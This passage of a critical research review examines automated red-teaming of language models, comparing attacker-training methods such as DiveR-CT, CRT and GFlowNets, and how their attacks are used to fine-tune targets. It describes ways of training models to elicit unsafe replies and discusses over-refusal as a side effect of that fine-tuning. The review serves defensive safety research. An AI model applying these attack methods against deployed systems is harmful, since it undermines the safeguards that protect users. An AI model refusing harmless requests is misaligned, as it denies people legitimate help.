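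The version with the whole-history reward has the highest mean semantic distance in the table, which is almost exactly what that reward measures, but it scores lower than the full method on both Vendi scores. Comparing each prompt with only its nearest neighbour also did slightly worse than using its 16 nearest, with a Vendi-semantic score of 0.113.

Another version kept the limit on the unsafe score but went back to rewarding clean text instead of limiting gibberish. Its Vendi-semantic score was 0.120, so the gain probably comes mostly from the limit on the unsafe score and little from the gibberish constraint. At any moment, the multiplier on the unsafe-score limit acts like CRT's weight, so the benefit probably comes from how the multiplier changes during training. Zhao and colleagues did not test this directly, for instance by replaying the same sequence of weights in CRT.

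### The test for overoptimization

Zhao and colleagues tested whether DiveR-CT reduces overoptimization by rescoring all the replies with a second classifier that was not used in training. If an attacker has learned the quirks of the first classifier, its ASR should be lower on the second.

Plain RL's ASR fell sharply on the second classifier. The falls were generally larger for attackers with a high ASR, and at the lowest level the second classifier gave a higher ASR than the first. Overoptimization cannot cause a rise, so some of the change must come from the classifiers' different thresholds for a successful attack. Comparing methods at the same level is safer, and DiveR-CT had the highest ASR on the second classifier at all three levels.

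Zhao and colleagues' paper names two different classifiers, and how much this result means depends on which one they used. The main text and the figure name a model from DaNLP, a library for processing Danish. The model card, the Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, describes it as a detector of offensive Danish text, built on a Danish language model, whereas the target's replies are in English. It was trained on social media posts labelled with the help of Denmark's public broadcaster, and the Alexandra Institute's *Hate Speech Detection* specifies that these were Facebook comments.

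The appendix instead names R4 Target, an English hate speech classifier from Facebook, which would be a sensible choice. If the experiment used R4 Target, the result supports DiveR-CT, although two hate speech classifiers can make the same mistakes. The Danish model's classifications of English text are probably unreliable, so a comparison that used them provides little evidence about overoptimization.

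### A broader safety classifier

ToxiGen-RoBERTa detects hateful text, so an attacker trained on it isn't rewarded for finding other kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama Guard 2, which covers more types of harm and reads the prompt together with the reply. Vendi-semantic was 0.070 for CRT and 0.110 for DiveR-CT, at an ASR of about 0.86 for both. This is close to the main result, so DiveR-CT's advantage does not depend on one classifier.

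Only DiveR-CT found prompts about cybersecurity, such as requests to attack databases or recover passwords. Finding a new category of attack is more useful than a higher diversity score, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of these prompts it found. The target's responses in the published examples also look harmless. One gives a made-up password that is just the digits in order, and another mostly repeats the request. Llama Guard 2 gave both a score of 99%. It also reads the prompt, so an alarming request may have been enough for a high score.

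### Stronger targets and the meaning of success

Because GPT-2 is an easy target, Zhao and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two larger models trained to refuse harmful requests, with 384,000 prompts per run. They left CRT's weight at its default of 1.0 and set DiveR-CT's threshold to −0.6 to match the ASR of plain RL. CRT's ASR fell sharply, while DiveR-CT kept a higher ASR and was also more diverse on most measures.

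This shows the practical value of a weight that adjusts itself. Zhao and colleagues did not retune CRT's weight as they had for GPT-2, so the result does not establish that CRT fails against stronger models. A larger weight might have restored much of the lost success.

Fixed novelty rewards have also caused problems in other work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both the attackers' variety and their success on unfamiliar attack goals, but also made training less stable, with some runs collapsing into very poor attackers.

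The larger problem with the Llama experiments is that none of the 18 successful attacks the paper prints for the two models looks like a serious safety failure. All six from plain RL led to polite refusals, for example to define a vulgar word or supply nude pictures, yet the classifier counted them as successes, with scores between 64% and 83%. CRT elicited a correct answer to a question about anatomy, which scored 98%. DiveR-CT's successes include a sarcastic remark about zombies, at 99%, and a joke about a fast-food order, at 94%.

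The examples are few and may not be typical. If they are typical, the ASR against these models mostly reflects false positives, and DiveR-CT's higher diversity means it found more varied ways to trigger classifier errors. The 20-token limit adds to the problem because the classifier receives only the opening of each reply, and a reply that begins by offering to help may go on to refuse.

The successes against GPT-2 are more convincing. In many of the examples from CRT and DiveR-CT, the target makes hateful generalizations about ethnic groups, religious groups or gay people. DiveR-CT's prompts also use a wider range of framings, including satire, slogans and jokes. But some of these examples are false positives too. A claim that cows are unethical scored 73%, and a reply that called the user a racist scored 51%. Other replies mostly repeat the prompt, which is still a flaw in the target, but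 one that an attacker can exploit by putting hateful words in the prompt.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Later papers often cite DiveR-CT without testing it. One exception is *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reimplements five attack methods and runs them with GPT-2 as both attacker and target. *RedRFT* reports that DiveR-CT beat CRT, but shows the results only in graphs, without numbers for each method. No method scored above 0.5 on the benchmark's combined measure of toxicity and diversity.

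The benchmark's version of DiveR-CT constrains only gibberish, so it does not really replicate Zhao and colleagues' result. The attacker still maximizes the unsafe score, which DiveR-CT was designed to avoid. The comparison therefore supports the neighbour reward and the gibberish constraint, but not the safety threshold. Zheng and colleagues also estimate diversity from each prompt's nearest neighbours, which is close to what DiveR-CT's reward encourages. They improve on the original experiments by excluding gibberish prompts when they count successes.

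*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested CRT and three other methods, but not DiveR-CT, against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It wrongly describes DiveR-CT as relaxing its safety constraints gradually during training, on an annealing schedule. The threshold stays fixed, and the weight on it follows no schedule.

Their results do add evidence that CRT works poorly against models with safety training. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, replies to CRT's prompts averaged 0.158, compared with 0.610 for CALM, a related method that rewards token-level novelty, and 0.651 for ToxiPrompt. CRT's prompts were also the most repetitive of the five methods, with a Self-BLEU of 0.466.

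Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) discuss DiveR-CT in *Jailbreak-R1* but leave it out of their experiments. Their definition of success is stricter than DiveR-CT's. The reply must be both harmful and relevant to a specific harmful request, so a refusal or an unrelated joke should count as a failure. Their attacker succeeded on 65.5% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Zhao and colleagues also attacked, but the two definitions differ too much to compare the rates.

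Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that differences in wording or embedding don't reliably reflect differences in strategy or harm. They instead count how many cells an attacker fills in a grid, where each cell combines a harm category with an attack style, such as violent crime with role play. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a basic RL attacker filled 58% of the grid, an attacker trained to sample prompts in proportion to their reward filled 81%, and their own method filled 97%. They tested neither CRT nor DiveR-CT, so it remains unknown whether DiveR-CT's higher Vendi scores would correspond to more filled cells.

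## Fine-tuning experiments that use the attacks to make models safer

In safety fine-tuning, developers can use successful attacks to train the target model to answer each attack prompt with a safe reply, usually a refusal. Diverse attacks should make better training data, because a model trained to refuse one kind of prompt may still fail on others. For example, one attack model trained by Perez and colleagues mostly generated versions of a single question about being invisible, and a chatbot fine-tuned on its output would mainly learn to refuse that question.

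Zhao and colleagues add that a model is more reliable on prompts that resemble its training examples than on unfamiliar ones, and that training on varied attacks leaves fewer prompts unfamiliar. More variety would add little, however, if a few hundred examples were enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general.

### The DiveR-CT experiment

Zhao and colleagues took prompts from three attackers: plain RL, CRT with a weight of 0.4 on the unsafe score, and DiveR-CT with a required average of 0.7. They processed each attacker's prompts in the same way:

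1. They kept the prompts whose responses scored above 0.5.
2. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 50 refusals and paired each prompt with one of them at random. The refusals are generic, and most just suggest a change of topic.
3. They mixed two parts Alpaca data with one part attacks, so that the model would keep its general abilities. They used all of Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples, so the mixture needed about 26,000 attacks.
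4. They trained the original GPT-2 target on the mixture for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data.

With three runs per attacker, this produced nine repaired models. Zhao and colleagues tested them on three public sets of attack prompts (AART, SAP and AdvBench) and four benchmarks of general ability (HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and Winogrande). The models mostly kept their general ability, and all three kinds of data made the target safer. DiveR-CT's data helped most, followed by CRT's and then plain RL's. The text gives only this order, without numbers or a significance test.

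The comparison between DiveR-CT and CRT is reasonably fair. Their runs had almost the same ASR, and neither method generated the test prompts, so both fine-tuned models were tested on unfamiliar attacks. Plain RL is harder to compare because its data came from runs with a much higher ASR. Its prompts probably had higher unsafe scores as well as less variety, and either could have affected the result. The higher ASR didn't give it more training data, since all three methods averaged over 350,000 successful prompts per run.

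More seriously, Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would look safe on all three attack sets. The Alpaca data makes that extreme unlikely, but training on a wider range of refused prompts could still make a model refuse more often in general. Some of those prompts were harmless, such as the question about whether cows are unethical, which scored high enough to pass the filter. The four general benchmarks would probably not detect an increase in refusals because they are multiple-choice tests. Evaluators usually score these by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

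The attack sets are also fixed. Zhao and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the fine-tuned models, which would have shown whether fine-tuning removed weaknesses or only blocked familiar prompts. And GPT-2 is a very small model that had no safety training. A modern chatbot already refuses most obvious attacks, so fine-tuning has to fix the failures that remain.

### Testing repaired models against other attackers

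Three other studies tested the same idea on newer models. None used DiveR-CT's data, but all three included a version of CRT. Their main attackers were generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which sample prompts with probability proportional to a reward.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained the attacker to minimize

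$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $R(x)$ is a reward that combines the unsafe score with how natural the prompt is, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the summed reward of all possible prompts. The expression is zero for every prompt only if $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$, meaning the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward. Lee and colleagues raised the unsafe score to the tenth power, so a prompt scoring 0.95 should come up about 1.7 times as often as an equally natural one scoring 0.90. Because results depended heavily on such settings, they added a second stage, which trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate the best prompts found in the first.

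Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chatbot with safety training, to refuse attack prompts. They made six versions, each trained on 1,024 prompts from a different attack method, paired with refusals that Gemma-2b-it had generated itself. They tested each version against the attacks from every method. The version trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other RL attackers best, while the other five all remained vulnerable to the two-stage GFlowNet.

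The training sets differed in how well the attacks worked as well as in diversity, so this is weaker support for diversity than it looks. Against the original Gemma model, 85% of the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts succeeded and none of CRT's did, so CRT's data contained no known failures to repair. Plain RL is a better comparison because its prompts succeeded 98% of the time, though they were almost identical to one another. Its poor result shows that a collapsed attacker makes poor training data, but it is little evidence about smaller differences in diversity, like the one between CRT and DiveR-CT.

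*Stable-GFlowNet* removes $Z$, which is hard to estimate and makes training unstable. Its attacker compares two prompts at a time, and $Z$ cancels out:

$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big)^2.$$

The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since noise could explain the difference, and gives no reward to prompts containing very improbable words. The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Chinese model. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of it with attacks from each of four methods, then tested each copy against the other methods' attacks. To count unique attacks, they grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups. The table gives averages over three runs.

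| Attacks used for the repair | Unique attacks per 1,024 prompts | ASR of standard GFlowNet | ASR of stabilized GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Standard GFlowNet | 18 | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stabilized GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | 0.75% |

The most diverse data gave the best protection, but protection from the other methods' data did not track the number of unique attacks. Jailbreak-R1 found four times as many unique attacks as the standard GFlowNet, yet its data protected the target much less. One likely reason is that the two GFlowNet attackers started from the same model and example prompts, so they probably wrote similar attacks. Another is that only 7% of Jailbreak-R1's prompts succeeded, and the researchers duplicated the successful ones to reach about 900. Rainbow Teaming, which rewrites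 prompts to fill a grid of topics and styles, may have had the same problem, because the paper gives its ASR as 66% in one table but lists only 38 successes in 1,024 prompts in another.

### Repairing the target during training

A GFlowNet can still settle on a few easy attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by fine-tuning the target at regular intervals during the attacker's training to refuse all the successful attacks found so far. Each time, they then reset the attacker to its starting state and cleared its memory of earlier prompts. Old attacks no longer earned much reward, so the new attacker had to find others. After five rounds, they combined the prompts from all rounds into one training set. The repeated fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of about 22.5 hours.

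DiveR-CT's neighbour reward also discourages repetition, but it does so by comparing embeddings. Repairing the target can do more because it may remove the underlying weakness, which would also stop differently worded attacks on it. Resetting the attacker may be important too, since Tava also kept updating the target and the attacker still lost about a third of its diversity.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on four chatbots with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each target on 1,024 prompts from one method and then attacked it with prompts from every method. They report the share of attacks that the target withstood. The table shows this share converted to ASR and averaged over the four targets.

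| Attacks used for the repair | ASR of CRT | ASR of GFlowNet | ASR of GFlowNet with repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Plain RL | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| CRT | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| GFlowNet with repeated repairs | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Targets repaired with CRT data withstood every CRT attack but failed against about half of those from the strongest attacker, which clearly illustrates the problem with narrow data. The abstract's headline improvement, from 0.07% to 31.28%, compares different attacks on two differently repaired versions of the Qwen target, not one model before and after repair. DiveR-CT's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the version repaired with GFlowNet data, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the version repaired with DiveR-CT data.

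The training data also made other models safer. Yun and colleagues used prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to fine-tune nine others, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On that model, the average attack success rate over all attack methods was 0.7% after fine-tuning on their data, compared with 29% for GFlowNet data and 36% for CRT data. Prompts found by attacking a small model can therefore help protect a much larger one, although the test attacks also came from attackers trained against the small model.

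As in the DiveR-CT experiment, some of the protection may come from refusing too much. One of the published attack prompts asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, and the target correctly recommended an antitoxin. Another asks for a US senator's phone number, and the target pointed to the senator's official website. Fine-tuning on such prompts teaches a model to refuse reasonable questions. Yun and colleagues found little change on six general benchmarks, but none of them measures refusals of harmless requests. One of the six, Winogrande, could hardly have shown a decline, because the original model scored 52% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. *Stable-GFlowNet* also relies on a multiple-choice test, the broad knowledge benchmark MMLU, where accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.2%.

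### How far diversity explains the results

These experiments consistently show that near-identical attacks make poor training data. There is weaker evidence that raising a diversity score makes a model safer. In Yun and colleagues' results, CRT's data protected the targets little better than plain RL's, even though CRT rewards novelty. This conflicts with the DiveR-CT experiment, where CRT's data did better.

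Yun and colleagues think embedding distance is the wrong measure. The CRT prompts they print are all about finding weaknesses in computer networks, even though CRT scored fairly well on embedding distance. They propose measuring how often Llama Guard 2 assigns two prompts to different harm categories. By this measure CRT and the ordinary GFlowNet did poorly, while the examples from the new method cover six of the eleven categories. DiveR-CT could have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining it with a classifier that recognizes types of attack.

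Even the success of repeated fine-tuning does not show that diversity made the models safer. Attacks from later rounds worked on a target that had already learned to refuse the earlier ones, so they were probably harder as well as different. A cleaner experiment would draw training sets of equal size and difficulty from one large pool of checked attacks, with some sets covering a few kinds of attack and others many. It would then test the fine-tuned models on new attacks and on harmless requests. None of these studies did this, so the claim that DiveR-CT's extra diversity makes models safer rests on Zhao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2.

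### The need for existing attack prompts

Zhao and colleagues object that GFlowNet attackers face a "chicken and egg" problem, since they need manually curated examples of successful attacks before they can find more. Lee and colleagues first trained theirs on 3,003 toxic prompts from two public datasets, SafetyDataset and AdvBench, whereas DiveR-CT starts from ordinary Alpaca instructions. Zhao and colleagues also argue that sampling in proportion to reward gives the attacker no incentive to look for entirely new kinds of attack.

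The head start does not explain why GFlowNets beat the other RL methods, because Lee and colleagues gave those methods the same initial training. Even with that training, CRT found no successful attacks on Gemma-2b-it. But starting without it is also difficult against a target with safety training, because almost no early prompts earn a reward. DiveR-CT's published successes against the Llama models do not show that it overcomes this difficulty, because most of them look like classifier errors.

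Later work answers only part of the objection. *Stable-GFlowNet* still trains its attacker on SafetyDataset and AdvBench first, and it includes both in the data for every repair. AdvBench, which was an independent test for DiveR-CT, therefore cannot be one for Stable-GFlowNet's repaired models. Yun and colleagues repair the model repeatedly, which does address the lack of incentive, because an attacker that keeps using old attacks stops earning rewards.
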